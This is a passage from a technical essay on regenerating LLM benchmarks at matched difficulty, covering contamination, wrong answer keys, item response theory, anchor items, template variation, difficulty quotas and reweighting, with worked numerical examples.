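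The poor results for rewording seem to conflict with the experiment by Schaeffer and colleagues, in which rewording the problems eliminated the contaminated models' advantage. But their models were far smaller and had to reproduce whole solutions. Three of the five benchmarks in the newer study are multiple-choice, so a model only has to recognize the right option.

### Should a new item agree with the old one?

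Fidelity makes most sense for a paraphrase, which is supposed to be the same question in other words. Even then, a low value can reflect the model more than the update. Shuffling the choices in MMLU changed 19% of the results, even though the questions and correct answers stayed the same. These models were probably unsure of many answers, so reordering the choices was enough to change which one they picked.

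Resistance has a similar problem because it counts changes in both directions. After mild contamination, Falcon3-10B's accuracy on the original GSM8K rose by only 0.8 percentage points, but the model lost 10.7% of the answers it had previously got right. A resistance value alone doesn't separate this kind of change, which barely raises the score, from memorization.

For a fresh draw from a template, item-by-item agreement is the wrong requirement. Two instances of Sophie's toy problem are different questions, and a model may solve one and fail the other. If it solves a share $p$ of a template's instances, two independent instances give the same result with probability

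$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 1 - 2p(1-p).$$

Suppose the evaluator replaces each item in the running example with an unrelated one from the same band. With the model's solve rates of 95%, 75% and 40%, the formula gives:

| Difficulty band | Share of test | Chance of the same result |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 0.905 |
| Medium | 30% | 0.625 |
| Hard | 20% | 0.520 |
| Whole test | 100% | 0.744 |

The new form is exactly as hard as the old one and the expected score is still 78%, but fidelity is only 0.74, lower than for MMLU translated into Chinese. Fidelity would be higher if the model almost always solved some templates and almost never solved others, because its results would then vary less between instances.

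Fidelity can also be well above zero when two tests are unrelated. Sun and colleagues say that turning GSM8K into a history test would lose fidelity, but a model that solved 78% of the items on each test would still get matching results on about 66% of them by chance. A fidelity of 0.74 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the model's accuracy on each version.

Random variation between runs causes the same problem. An agent with an 80% chance of solving each task would get the same result on only 68% of tasks, on average, if it took an unchanged test twice. Sun and colleagues set the fidelity of an unchanged benchmark to 1 by definition, which is reasonable for multiple-choice questions when the evaluator always takes the model's most probable option. For agents, the evaluator should measure how much the results vary when the same test is repeated, as Mahmud and colleagues did,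 before attributing a change in results to the update.

So the low fidelity of rewritten questions is not evidence against generating new ones from rules. Comparing only average scores can still mislead, because a new form could have easier arithmetic but harder wording, and the two might cancel out. With templates, an evaluator can check for this by comparing the model's success rate on each template over many instances, which is better evidence than a single pair of items.

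The resistance results apply only partly to questions regenerated from a template. None of the 20 strategies drew new numbers from a template, so although rewording failed, that doesn't show that redrawing the numbers fails. The newly written questions are a closer comparison, and they resisted contamination well. But the contaminated models had trained only on the original questions, so the results don't cover a developer who trains on a public generator's output. An evaluator could test that case by training a model on old forms and other output from the generator before giving it a new form.

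### Wrong answer keys

A language model that rewrites a question can also get its answer wrong. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RePro*, compared their own method with three older ways of rewriting math problems:

| Method | Correct keys, GSM8K | Correct keys, MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-Dataset (writes similar problems) | 87.1% | 80.0% |
| ITD (rewords problems) | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| VarBench (fills templates) | 95.1% | 87.4% |
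| RePro (keeps only proved answers) | 100% | 100% |

ITD is supposed to leave the numbers and the calculation alone, and it still produced wrong keys for about one GSM8K problem in nine.

Errors were more common in harder problems. For Auto-Dataset and ITD, about 10% of keys were wrong at the two easiest levels of MATH and 20–25% at the two hardest. If 10% of the easy keys in the running example were wrong, 15% of the medium ones and 25% of the hard ones, the model's expected score would fall from 78% to about 68%. Someone who saw only the scores might conclude that the model had memorized the old test.

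RePro avoids this by translating each rewritten problem into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. An automated prover then looks for a proof of the answer, and RePro discards the problem if the prover finds none. The proof guarantees the answer to the Lean version, but a language model must still judge whether that version matches the English. Zhou and colleagues require the model to confirm the match three times in a row. In an audit of 2,400 rewritten problems from all four methods, human judgments agreed fully with the automatic results.

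The disadvantage is that the method fails on many problems. RePro produced a usable rewrite for 88.3% of the GSM8K problems but only 59.2% of the MATH problems, and its success rate fell as difficulty rose. A test made only of the successful rewrites would therefore have too few hard problems. The prover had only 8 billion parameters, so a stronger one should fail on fewer problems.

Other quality filters have the same side effect. In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) had several language models write tests in computer science, medicine, mathematics and reasoning about other people's minds. Each model received a summary of the subject and quotas for topics, formats and five difficulty levels. A panel of at least ten models then answered the questions, and automatic checks removed questions that looked ambiguous, impossible to score or marked with the wrong answer.

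The checks kept 14,893 of 16,669 questions, including 96% of the easiest level but only 80% of the hardest. Filtering the running example at similar rates (95%, 90% and 80%, from easiest to hardest) would raise the model's expected score slightly, from 78% to about 79%. An evaluator can avoid this shift by writing more hard questions until every difficulty band is back to its original size.

It's unclear how many of the discarded questions were faulty. The automatic checks removed 10.7% of questions, while at least one of two human reviewers saw a fatal flaw in 5 of the 146 generated questions they checked, or 3.4%. The reviewers often disagreed about quality, so they may have missed errors. But the automatic checks may also have removed some sound questions, particularly hard ones that most of the panel got wrong.

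The checks rejected 3.5% of the questions written by GPT-5 mini and 14.1% of those written by Qwen3-Next. Skill at answering questions correlated only moderately with skill at writing them (rank correlation 0.37), so an evaluator shouldn't choose a writer by test scores alone.

Zheng and colleagues also found that writers with more rejected questions tended to produce tests that separated strong models from weak ones less well, even after filtering. The correlation was −0.62, but it was based on only six writers. The result is plausible, since a wrong answer key can penalize models that know the right answer.

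### Choosing questions because models fail them

Some update methods deliberately make a benchmark harder. *ARENABENCHER* (Liu, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) has GPT-4o describe the skill that a question tests and write five candidate questions that test it. GPT-4o also checks the answers. Three models, drawn from a pool of six, then attempt the candidates, and the ones they do worst on become examples for the next round. After three rounds, the hardest candidate replaces the original question.

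The effect on scores was large:

| Model | GSM8K before | GSM8K after | CommonsenseQA before | CommonsenseQA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 74.1% | 26.4% | 60.6% | 32.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.8% | 52.1% | 53.0% | 26.7% |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 52.2% | 39.4% | 48.1% | 28.4% |

Deliberately making the questions harder can help with a saturated benchmark, but lower scores are then no evidence of memorization. It also didn't separate models better on GSM8K, where the average distance of a model's score from the group mean fell from 15.2 to 12.2 points. An evaluator can instead steer the rewriting towards a chosen difficulty.

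Selecting for failure also tends to select broken questions, since every model fails a question with a wrong answer key. If 5% of candidates had wrong keys that slipped past the check, a set of five would contain at least one 23% of the time, and that question would often look like the hardest. In practice the problem was smaller. Human reviewers judged 96 of 100 updated GSM8K questions correct and 95 faithful to the original skill. One of the failures was unsolvable because it left out a time needed to compare two speeds.

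The ranking changed too. Llama-3.2-3B was 22 points ahead of the Mistral model on the original GSM8K and 13 points behind it on the new version. Llama may have memorized more of the original, or the new questions may depend more on skills that Mistral has.

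## What "equally difficult" means and how to measure it

"Hard" means something different in each of the methods described so far. DeReLab's hard problems have more nodes in the graph, MATH gives each problem a level from 1 to 5, and ArenaBencher picks the questions its panel of models does worst on. Two forms can therefore be equally difficult by one of these standards but not by another.

### Structural, judged and empirical difficulty

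Structural difficulty comes from properties of the item, such as the number of steps or the size of the numbers. It is the easiest kind to hold constant because a generator can control it before anyone has answered a question. Judged difficulty is how hard the designer or other readers think the item is. Empirical difficulty depends on how often a panel of people or models solves the item.

Sometimes structure predicts empirical difficulty almost perfectly. In a digit span test, people repeat a string of digits from memory. *Real-Time Generative Adaptive Digit Span Testing* reports a correlation of 0.98 to 0.99 between string length and measured difficulty for Navy recruits. But a language model with the digits in its prompt can copy them, so 5 digits and 12 digits would be about equally easy for it.

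Even for people, a question's structure can be a poor guide to its difficulty. Meisner, Luecht and Reckase (1993), in *The Comparability of the Statistical Characteristics of Test Items*, wrote 16 templates for the ACT, an American college admissions test. They restricted the numbers so that all instances of a template would need nearly identical skills. Each of eight test forms included one instance of every template, and about 426 students took each form. For 6 of the 16 templates, the instances differed in difficulty by more than chance would explain.

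One of those templates asked for the sum of the two solutions of an equation such as $x^2 + x - 12 = 0$. The solutions are 3 and −4, so the answer is −1. About 46% of students solved the versions with a middle coefficient of 1, compared with 56% for versions with a coefficient of 2, 3 or 4. All versions take the same steps, and a designer going by the size of the numbers would probably have expected the larger coefficients to be harder. Perhaps the coefficient of 1 confused students because it isn't written out.

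Another template asked for the smallest integer greater than a square root, such as $\sqrt{53}$. Versions with answers of 9 or 10 were harder than those with answers of 7, 8 or 11, which doesn't fit any obvious rule.

Another problem with judged difficulty is that human labels mostly reflect what people find hard, which may not be what current models find hard, as Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*. The two are related, though. Their paper cites Easy2Hard-Bench, an earlier benchmark whose empirical difficulty estimates agreed with people's judgments better than GPT-4's difficulty ratings did.

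Empirical difficulty determines the expected score, so two forms of the benchmark need to match on it. Structural difficulty is useful to the extent that it predicts empirical difficulty for the models under test.

### The item response model

The obvious measure of empirical difficulty is the failure rate, but that also depends on who is answering. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, separates the two influences. Its one-parameter model gives the probability of a correct answer as

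$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(\theta - b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}.$$

$\theta$ is the ability of the model taking the test and $b$ is the difficulty of the item, both on the same scale. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the difference $\theta - b$ into the probability that the model solves the item. That probability is 50% if ability equals difficulty, 73% if ability is one unit higher, 88% if it is two units higher, and 27% if it is one unit lower.

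If the model in the running example has an ability of 1, its solve rates give the difficulty of each band, and from those the formula predicts how a weaker model would do:

| Difficulty band | Share of test | $b$ | Model with $\theta = 1$ | Model with $\theta = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | −1.94 | 95% | 87% |
| Medium | 30% | −0.10 | 75% | 52% |
| Hard | 20% | 1.41 | 40% | 20% |
| Whole test | 100% | | 78% | 63% |

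Now suppose an evaluator tries an old item on three models with abilities of −1, 0 and 1, and they fail it half the time on average. A year later the evaluator writes a replacement and tries it on three newer models with abilities of 1, 2 and 3, which also fail half the time. By failure rate the two items are equally hard. In fact the old one has a difficulty of 0 and the new one a difficulty of 2:

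| | Failure rate, older panel | Failure rate, newer panel |
|---|---|---|
| Old item ($b = 0$) | 50% | 15% |
| New item ($b = 2$) | 85% | 50% |

A model with an ability of 1 would solve the old item 73% of the time and the new one 27% of the time. If an evaluator built a whole form this way, the model's score would drop sharply, and the evaluator could easily blame contamination.

Sun, Yu and colleagues prefer the item response model for a slightly different reason. They argue that an item's difficulty should depend on how capable the models that fail it are, as well as on how many fail. But the one-parameter model doesn't account for this capability within a single panel. If every model attempts every item equally often, the estimate of $b$ depends only on the item's total number of right answers. An item that only the six strongest of 12 models solve gets the same difficulty as one that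 only the six weakest solve. The item response model has an advantage over failure rates when different panels attempt different items.

For multiple-choice questions the formula needs another term, because a model can guess. The study uses $g + (1 - g)\,\sigma(\theta - b)$, where $g$ is the chance of guessing correctly. With four choices $g$ is 0.25, so even a model with very low ability gets about a quarter of the items right.

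### Estimating difficulty from a panel

$\theta$ and $b$ are unknown in advance, so both have to be estimated from the results. Sun, Yu and colleagues did this for 25 benchmarks, most of them with 12 models ranging from 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters. To choose the models, they divided a public leaderboard into ten tiers by score, picked one model at random from each tier, and added one more from the top and one from the bottom.

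Each model tried every item 32 times on four small sets of competition problems, 8 times on the other math benchmarks, and 4 times on the benchmarks in coding, science, logic, medicine and instruction-following. For agent tasks, the researchers used existing results from 15 to 66 proprietary models, with one attempt per task.

This gives a table with a row for each item, a column for each model, and the model's success rate in each cell. Before fitting anything, Sun, Yu and colleagues checked the table in two ways.

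The researchers first checked whether the results were informative enough to compare the difficulty of items, which is impossible if the panel solves all of them or none. They measured this with $4p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the success rate. The value is 1 when $p$ is 50% and 0 when $p$ is 0% or 100%. They required an average of at least 0.3 both across models and across items.

The other check tested whether results followed a consistent order. A stronger model should usually do at least as well as a weaker one on each item, and each model should do at least as well on easier items as on harder ones. The researchers allowed exceptions in up to 30% of comparisons, and every benchmark passed. Stronger models did worse than weaker ones in 5% of comparisons on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, and in 26% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Lucky guesses probably explain some of the difference,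 but "equally difficult" still has a clearer meaning for the logic puzzles, because the same ones tend to be hard for most models.

The fitting program then searched for abilities and difficulties that would make the observed results likely, starting from the assumption that both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Three further checks confirmed that the calculation had converged.

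Sun, Yu and colleagues also tried richer statistical models. One gives each item a second number for how sharply it separates strong from weak language models. A standard criterion that penalizes complexity favored the one-parameter model over this one on 21 of the 25 benchmarks, and on the other four the richer model's estimates were unreliable. Others give each language model several abilities, but those fits mostly failed to converge. These results are a good practical reason to use the one-parameter model, but they don't show that difficulty is a single quantity. Twelve language models are too few to reveal much about separate skills.

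To see how much the panel mattered, the researchers removed one of the 12 models at a time and estimated the difficulties again. The new estimates correlated with the originals at 0.99 on average and never below 0.91, so no single model determines the result. But this is a mild test, because each new panel keeps 11 of the 12 models. It can't show how the estimates would change with only frontier models or only models from one developer.

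A panel's range of ability matters because a model's results are most informative about items it solves roughly half the time. For a model of known ability that makes $n$ attempts at an item, the standard error of the item's estimated difficulty $b$ is $1/\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the model's chance of solving it. With 32 attempts, this is 0.35 for an item the model solves 50% of the time and 0.81 for one it solves 5% of the time. A panel of weak models therefore can't distinguish hard items from very hard ones.

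Even those figures are optimistic, because repeated attempts by one model aren't independent evidence about the item. A model that knows the trick to a problem will probably use it on most of its 32 attempts. Adding different models, rather than more attempts, helps with this.

Contamination affects the panel too. If several of its models have memorized an item, the item will look easier than it is.

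### Placing a new form on the old scale

The formula uses only the difference between $\theta$ and $b$, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary, and adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty changes none of the predictions. If an evaluator fits the old form with one panel and the new form with a stronger one, and each fit puts the average model at 0, the new items will look easier than they are. To compare the forms, the two fits need something in common.

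One option is to keep some old items in the new form as anchors. Suppose the anchors have an average difficulty of 0.2 in the old fit and −0.6 in the new one. The items haven't changed, so the panel must be 0.8 units stronger. Adding 0.8 to every difficulty in the new fit puts the new items on the old scale. Baker, of the University of Wisconsin, tested one method for this kind of conversion on simulated exams and found that the results varied little between samples or among the three arrangements of anchor items he used.

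The other option is to keep some models. Sun, Yu and colleagues do this when they write extra items for a benchmark. They hold each model's ability at its value from the original fit, run the same models on the new item, and estimate only the item's difficulty. If the formula has no guessing term, the estimate is the value of $b$ at which the expected number of right answers equals the observed number. Suppose three anchor models with abilities of 0, 1 and 2 each try a new item ten times and get 3, 5 and 7 right, for a total of 15. At $b = 1$ the formula gives expected counts of 2.7, 5 and 7.3, which also add up to 15, so the new item's difficulty is 1.

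Anchor models let the evaluator replace every old item, but they have to stay available and unchanged for years. Models with downloadable weights are safer than hosted ones, which companies update and retire.

Sun, Yu and colleagues rescale each benchmark's difficulties to run from 0 to 1 before comparing benchmarks. An evaluator who rescaled two forms separately in this way could miss a large difference between them. For example, if every new item were one unit harder than the old item it replaced, the two forms' rescaled difficulties would be identical.

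### When the anchors have leaked

Anchor items have to be old, so they are the most likely to have leaked. In the example above, the anchors should have an average difficulty of −0.6 in the new fit. If the newer models have memorized some of them, the average might be −1.1 instead. The evaluator would then conclude that the panel is 1.3 units stronger and add 1.3 to every new difficulty instead of the correct 0.8. Every new item would look half a unit harder than it is.

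This error hides the memorization the evaluator wants to detect. Making every item in the running example half a unit harder would lower the expected score from 78% to 71%. So if a model fell from 78% to 71% because it had memorized part of the old form, an evaluator using the faulty correction would attribute the whole drop to harder questions.

Anchor models can cause the same error. If they memorized old items, the original fit overestimated their abilities, and the new items they fail will look harder than they are.

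If only a few anchor items have leaked, they should stand out. For example, if most anchors become 0.8 units easier between fits but two become 2.5 units easier, the evaluator can drop those two. If all the anchors have leaked to a similar degree, none will stand out. Keeping the anchors secret helps, as does using anchor models that finished training before the old form came out. But older models tend to be weaker, so they give little information about the hardest items.

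Fresh instances of old templates could also serve as anchors. A memorized answer would no longer work, though a memorized method still might. In *Transfer between the variants of quantitative items*, 406 college students took two math tests and did better on questions in the second if they had seen close variants in the first. Questions that looked similar but were mathematically different interfered with this benefit. Using fresh instances as anchors also depends on instances of a template being equally difficult, and the ACT results show that they sometimes aren't.

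### How much instances of one template differ

Educational testers studied this question because admissions tests constantly need new items. They call a template an item model and its instances clones, variants or isomorphs. They normally estimate each new item's difficulty by trying it out on students, but Gierl and Lai (2013), in *Automated Item Generation*, note that this is often not feasible for the thousands of items a computer can generate. Testers can instead estimate the template's difficulty once and assign it to every instance.

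In *A Feasibility Study of On-the-Fly Item Generation in Adaptive Testing*, Bejar, Lawless and colleagues (2003) turned 147 mathematics questions from the GRE, a graduate school admission test, into templates. Test developers rejected any template whose instances seemed to vary too much in difficulty.

One original question described a map on which 1 centimeter represents 30 kilometers. It asked which is greater, the distance on the map between two cities 2,000 kilometers apart or 60 centimeters. The template allows a scale of 30, 60 or 90, a distance of 2,000 or 4,000, and either metric or imperial units. The second quantity is the first rounded down to a multiple of 10. This keeps the comparison similar in every instance, but it also means the first quantity is always the right answer. A student or a language model that had seen a few instances could answer without calculating. Bejar and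 colleagues warned that test-takers could exploit such similarities between instances.

Assigning one difficulty to all of a template's instances makes a test less precise if their difficulties differ. Suppose half of the instances have a difficulty of −1 and half have a difficulty of 1. A test-taker with an ability of 2 solves 95% of the easier ones and 73% of the harder ones, or 84% overall. The same test-taker would have an 88% chance of solving a single item with a difficulty of 0. For a test-taker with an ability of −2, the figures are 16% for the template and 12% for the single item. The template separates strong test-takers from weak ones less sharply than the single item would, so each answer provides less information about ability.

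Bejar and colleagues simulated this for a 28-question adaptive test, which chooses each question based on how the test-taker has done so far. They tried standard deviations of about 0.15, 0.49 and 0.58 in the difficulty of a template's instances. Scores were not systematically too high or too low at any of these levels. Precision was almost unaffected at the lowest level and got worse at the other two, though the researchers thought a slightly longer test could make up for it.

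Those three amounts were assumptions, however. Bejar and colleagues had no measurements of how much instances differ, so they based the amounts on the variation in repeated difficulty estimates for identical items. Some real templates may vary more than their worst case.

They also gave the experimental test to real students. Among 243 who had already taken the GRE, the new and earlier scores had a correlation of 0.87, about as high as when people retake the GRE. At least half of each person's questions came from templates. But the average score was 25 points lower, 693 instead of 718, which the researchers attributed to regression to the mean and possibly to weaker motivation. The correlation can't rule out that the new questions were harder, because it would be the same if everyone's score fell by 25 points. That kind of shift is the main worry when regenerating a benchmark.

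The most direct evidence comes from another part of the study, in which 277 students each took one of three forms made from the same 20 templates. The difficulties of matching instances correlated at 0.80 to 0.88 between forms, so most of the variation in difficulty came from the template. Some of the rest came from the particular instance, and some is chance, because only about 90 students took each form.

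The results for verbal questions were similar. *An Analysis of Similarities in Item Functioning* reports that variants of GRE antonym and analogy questions were very similar in difficulty. Its simulations projected that using one set of estimates for a whole family of variants would reduce precision by less than 10%.

Instead of assuming that instances are identical, an evaluator can estimate how much they differ. Glas and van der Linden (2003), in *Computerized adaptive testing with item cloning*, proposed a model in which every template has its own distribution of item properties. For difficulty alone, a simple version is

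$$b_{ti} \sim N(\mu_t, \tau_t^2),$$

where $b_{ti}$ is the difficulty of instance $i$ of template $t$, $\mu_t$ is the template's average difficulty, and $\tau_t$ is the standard deviation among its instances. A large $\tau_t$ marks a template that needs narrower ranges or that the designer should split in two, as with the quadratic equations.

In simulations, Lathrop and Cheng (2016), in *Item Cloning Variation and the Impact on the Parameters of Response Models*, found that ignoring this variation biased the estimates for items but had little effect on the estimated abilities of test-takers. Ignoring it is therefore probably acceptable when the goal is only to rank models, but not when the goal is to show that two forms are equally difficult, because the item estimates are the evidence for that.

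Differences between instances partly cancel out over a whole form. Meisner and colleagues found no significant difference in average score between their eight forms, even though six of the templates were uneven. If the difficulty of each template's instances has a standard deviation of 0.5, the average difficulty of a form with one instance from each of 400 templates has a standard deviation of only $0.5/\sqrt{400}$, or 0.025. With 16 templates, it is 0.125. This calculation assumes that the deviations are independent. If every template's new instances have bigger numbers than the original question, as in Sophie's toy problem, the differences may all be in the same direction, and adding more templates won't remove them.

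## Keeping the share of easy and hard questions constant

A form's difficulty mix is the distribution of its items over the difficulty scale. A coarse description of it is a list of shares, such as 50% easy, 30% medium and 20% hard. If $w_b$ is the share of items in band $b$ and $p_b$ is the model's solve rate in that band, the expected score is

$$\text{score} = \sum_b w_b\,p_b.$$

The score therefore moves when the shares move, even if the model stays the same. Suppose a new form of the 400-item test has 40% easy items and 30% hard ones:

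| Difficulty band | Model solves | Old form | Expected right | New form | Expected right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 200 | 190 | 160 | 152 |
| Medium | 75% | 120 | 90 | 120 | 90 |
| Hard | 40% | 80 | 32 | 120 | 48 |
| Whole test | | 400 | 312 (78%) | 400 | 290 (72.5%) |

The model loses 5.5 points, which an evaluator could easily mistake for the effect of memorization. The weaker model from the item response example, with an ability of 0, falls 6.8 points, from 63.4% to 56.6%. The gap between the two models changes much less, from 14.6 to 15.9 points.

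Few benchmark designers sample in a way that would control the mix of easy and hard questions. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, found that only 17.1% used random sampling or stratified sampling, which draws separately from each group of items. Another 27.0% used convenience samples, such as questions from an existing exam.

### Quotas

The most direct way to hold the mix constant is to draw a fixed number of items from each band:

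1. Divide the difficulty scale into bands and record the old form's share in each.
2. Generate more items than the new form needs, and draw each band's quota from them.
3. Try the new items on a panel of models that excludes the models under test.
4. Replace items that turn out to belong in another band, or correct the score by reweighting.

*Spatial CAPTCHA* (2025), a generator of spatial puzzles, sets the limits of its three difficulty bands so that about a third of its output falls in each, then samples the bands in fixed proportions. An evaluator regenerating a benchmark has to keep the limits from the old form. Recalculating them on a harder new form would again put a third of the items in each band, so the two forms would appear to have the same mix.

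The panel should exclude the models under test, because otherwise their failures would help decide which items count as hard. The panel's results also need a link to the old scale, for instance through anchor items. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) criticizes the first two versions of the Hugging Face leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, for lacking such a link. Big Bench, one of the leaderboard's benchmarks, was partly comparable across both versions and could have provided the link.

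Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, used quotas to build GSM1k, a handwritten counterpart to GSM8K with 1,205 new problems. They counted the arithmetic steps in each GSM8K solution and asked annotators for problems with the same distribution of step counts. The new problems had slightly larger answers than the old ones, so the researchers discarded some until the answer sizes matched as closely as possible.

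GSM1k's step quotas applied to the problems requested, and about a third of the 2,108 problems written were later dropped because a second annotator did not reach the same answer. Longer problems give annotators more chances to disagree, so GSM1k may have ended up with too few of them. Applying quotas to the problems that pass every check is safer.

Because step counts measure difficulty only roughly, Zhang, Da and colleagues also compared the two sets in other ways. In 15 minutes, annotators solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems. With 14 annotators, that difference could easily be chance. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predates GSM8K, also did about equally well on both sets. Using models that can't have seen the old test is a good idea, but these two are very weak, so their results provide little evidence about the harder problems.

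On the matched set, accuracy fell by up to 8% for some models, while the leading models of 2024 showed little or no drop. Matching the difficulty mix makes memorization a more plausible explanation for the large drops.

### Reweighting

If the new form misses its quotas, the evaluator can calculate the solve rate in each band and average the rates, weighted by the old shares. Statisticians call this post-stratification. For the form with 160 easy, 120 medium and 120 hard items, the raw score is 72.5%, but the reweighted score is 0.5 × 95% + 0.3 × 75% + 0.2 × 40%, or 78% again.

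In *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) had language models rewrite questions in the styles of 1,200 invented people. An automatic check discarded rewrites that had lost information needed for the answer. This removed different questions from different styles, so the mix of easy and hard questions could vary between them. The researchers grouped the original questions into ten difficulty levels and weighted the surviving rewrites to restore the original mix.

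The ten difficulty levels were based on the average results of the same models being evaluated. If those models had memorized some of the original questions, those questions would be rated easy regardless of their real difficulty. Using separate models that had not been trained on the questions to set the levels would avoid this.

Reweighting can make a score less precise. Suppose a generator produces a form with 240 easy, 140 medium and only 20 hard items. The raw score would be about 85%. Reweighting brings the expected score back to 78%, but each hard item counts four times as much as it would in a form that met its quotas. The standard error rises from 1.8 to 2.5 points, and returning it to 1.8 would take about twice as many items in the same proportions. Reweighting cannot correct a form that has no hard items.

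Unequal numbers don't always make the score less precise, however. With 160, 120 and 120 items, the reweighted standard error is 1.7 points, slightly lower than with exact quotas, because the model's results vary more on hard items than on easy ones. An evaluator can therefore deliberately oversample a band and reweight the results afterwards. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) uses weights to shrink a benchmark. It divides the questions into difficulty groups of roughly equal size, keeps the question nearest each group's median, and weights that question by the group's share of the benchmark.

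Quotas are the better default for most regenerated tests because the score stays a plain average that anyone can recompute without having to trust a set of weights. Reweighting is a good repair if the evaluator fixes the weights before seeing the scores. Neither method controls the mix of difficulty within each band. If the old hard questions cluster near the bottom of the hard band and the new ones near the top, the new test will be harder even though the shares match.

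### How far a different mix can move a score

Comparing the full distributions avoids the problem with bands. Sun, Yu and colleagues treat a benchmark as a set of points on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1, with equal weight on each item. They prove a limit on how much a different mix can distort the score gap between two models. With the old form as the target, it is

$$|D_{\text{new}} - D_{\text{old}}| \le L \cdot W_1.$$

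$D$ is the gap between the two models' expected scores on a form. $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance between the two difficulty distributions, which is the least work needed to turn one into the other. Moving a share of the items along the difficulty scale takes work equal to that share times the distance moved. $L$ is the steepest slope of the gap curve, which plots the difference between the models' solve rates against difficulty.

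The proof uses the fact that moving an item a distance $d$ along the scale changes its contribution to the gap by at most $L \cdot d$. Adding this up over all the moves limits the gap to $L$ times the total distance moved, so the set of moves with the smallest total distance gives the tightest limit.

The same argument applies to one model's score if $L$ is the steepest slope of that model's solve-rate curve. Suppose the three bands of the running example are at difficulties of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, with straight lines joining their solve rates. Changing the 50/30/20 mix to 40/30/30 moves 10% of the items from 0.2 to 0.8, so the distance is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. The curve is steepest between medium and hard, where the solve rate falls by 35 points over 0.3 of the scale, a slope of about 1.17. The limit is therefore 0.06 × 1.17, or about 7 points, compared with an actual shift of 5.5. The limit is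 higher because it applies the steepest slope to the whole move from 0.2 to 0.8.

For the gap between the stronger and the weaker model, the steepest slope is only about 0.5, so this change of mix can shift the gap by at most 3 points. The gap is 14.6 points on the old form, so the shift can't reverse the models' expected order. A mismatch in the mix can therefore make absolute scores incomparable without changing the ranking.

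An evaluator can also use the inequality to decide how closely to match two forms. In the example, the distance must stay below about 0.0086 to guarantee a shift of at most 1 point, so no more than five of the 400 items can move from easy to hard.

A solve-rate curve estimated from a few items per band will give only a rough slope. The one-parameter item response model provides an upper bound, because its solve-rate curve never falls faster than 1/4 per unit of difficulty. If the 0-to-1 scale covers $R$ of those units, the slope $L$ is at most $R/4$. In the example, $R$ is about 5.6, so the slope is at most 1.4, which gives a slightly looser limit of 8.4 points.

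### When one number is not enough

The inequality assumes that a model does equally well on any two sets of items with the same difficulty. Suppose half of the old hard items involve long arithmetic, and the model solves 60% of these, while the other half involve unusual wording, and it solves 20% of those. Its solve rate on hard items is 40%. If all the hard items in a new form involve long arithmetic but have the same measured difficulty as the old ones, the Wasserstein distance is zero, but the expected score rises from 78% to 82%.

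Sun, Yu and colleagues had only 12 models on most benchmarks, so they could not rule out cases like this. Memorization also violates the assumption, because it raises solve rates on old items without making the new ones easier.

An evaluator can guard against shifts between skills by setting quotas for combinations of difficulty and topic. *CoEval* (2026) generates items this way, guaranteeing each combination of the chosen attributes at least an equal share of the total, rounded down, and reporting how many items each combination actually received. But each added attribute multiplies the number of combinations. With 3 difficulty bands, 5 topics and 4 kinds of reasoning, a 400-item form split equally has only 6 or 7 items for each of the 60 combinations.

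Using equal numbers of items from each band also changes the difficulty mix. In the running example, a form with a third of its items in each band would give the model 70% instead of 78%, unless the evaluator reweighted the score. For templates, a simpler solution is to include one instance of each template in every form, as Mirzadeh and colleagues did. This keeps the topics and solution methods constant, so the evaluator only needs to check the difficulty of the instances.

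### Uneven benchmarks and gaps in the scale

Sun, Yu and colleagues also measured how far 25 existing benchmarks were from an even spread of difficulty. Ten had a Wasserstein distance of at least 0.10. ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, had the largest at 0.178, and MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH, had 0.164. They prove that an even spread is the safest target when nobody knows at which difficulties two models will differ. But the target for a regenerated benchmark is the old form's difficulty mix, because a more even mix would break the comparison with old scores.

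Their method for evening out a benchmark is still useful because it can match any target mix of difficulties. To choose 400 new items from a larger pool, an evaluator would go through the old items in order of difficulty and pick the closest unused new item for each. This amounts to setting quotas for very narrow bands of difficulty. The researchers used the method to even out eight math benchmarks and compared each one's ranking of models with the ranking from the other seven. Agreement improved for five benchmarks and stayed the same for three, and the average rank correlation rose from 0.89 to 0.93. Removing the same number of items at random had almost no effect.

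Eight of the 25 benchmarks had no items across a stretch of at least 0.10 on the difficulty scale. HumanEval's largest gap was 0.165, despite its 164 problems. Sun, Yu and colleagues show that if a model improves only within such a gap, the benchmark may miss the improvement no matter how many times the model takes the test. This is a worst case, because real improvements usually extend to somewhat easier and harder items. Even so, two forms with matching shares of easy and hard questions can have gaps in different places, so one may register progress that the other misses.

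BenchFill, the researchers' tool for closing gaps, prompts a language model to rewrite existing items so that their difficulty falls in the middle of a gap. A panel of models with known abilities attempts each rewrite, and the results give its difficulty. The rewrites closest to the target serve as examples for the next round, and the process runs for up to eight rounds.

Adding three items to each of eight benchmarks reduced the combined length of the three largest gaps by 21% to 39%, with an average of 33%. The same number of rewrites without this feedback reduced it by 18% on average. The chosen items missed their target difficulty by only 0.005 on average, and all 24 passed review by human experts.

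The researchers also fine-tuned three models to improve in the region of a gap, using a different 30-problem competition exam for each. The original exams detected none of the improvements, but with one BenchFill item added to each, they detected all three. Nearly all of the extra gain came from the added item. The average scores imply that the models solved it on 23, 27 and 32 more of their 32 attempts after training. One well-placed item can therefore reveal a change, but it can't show whether the model improved across a whole range of difficulty or only on problems like that one.

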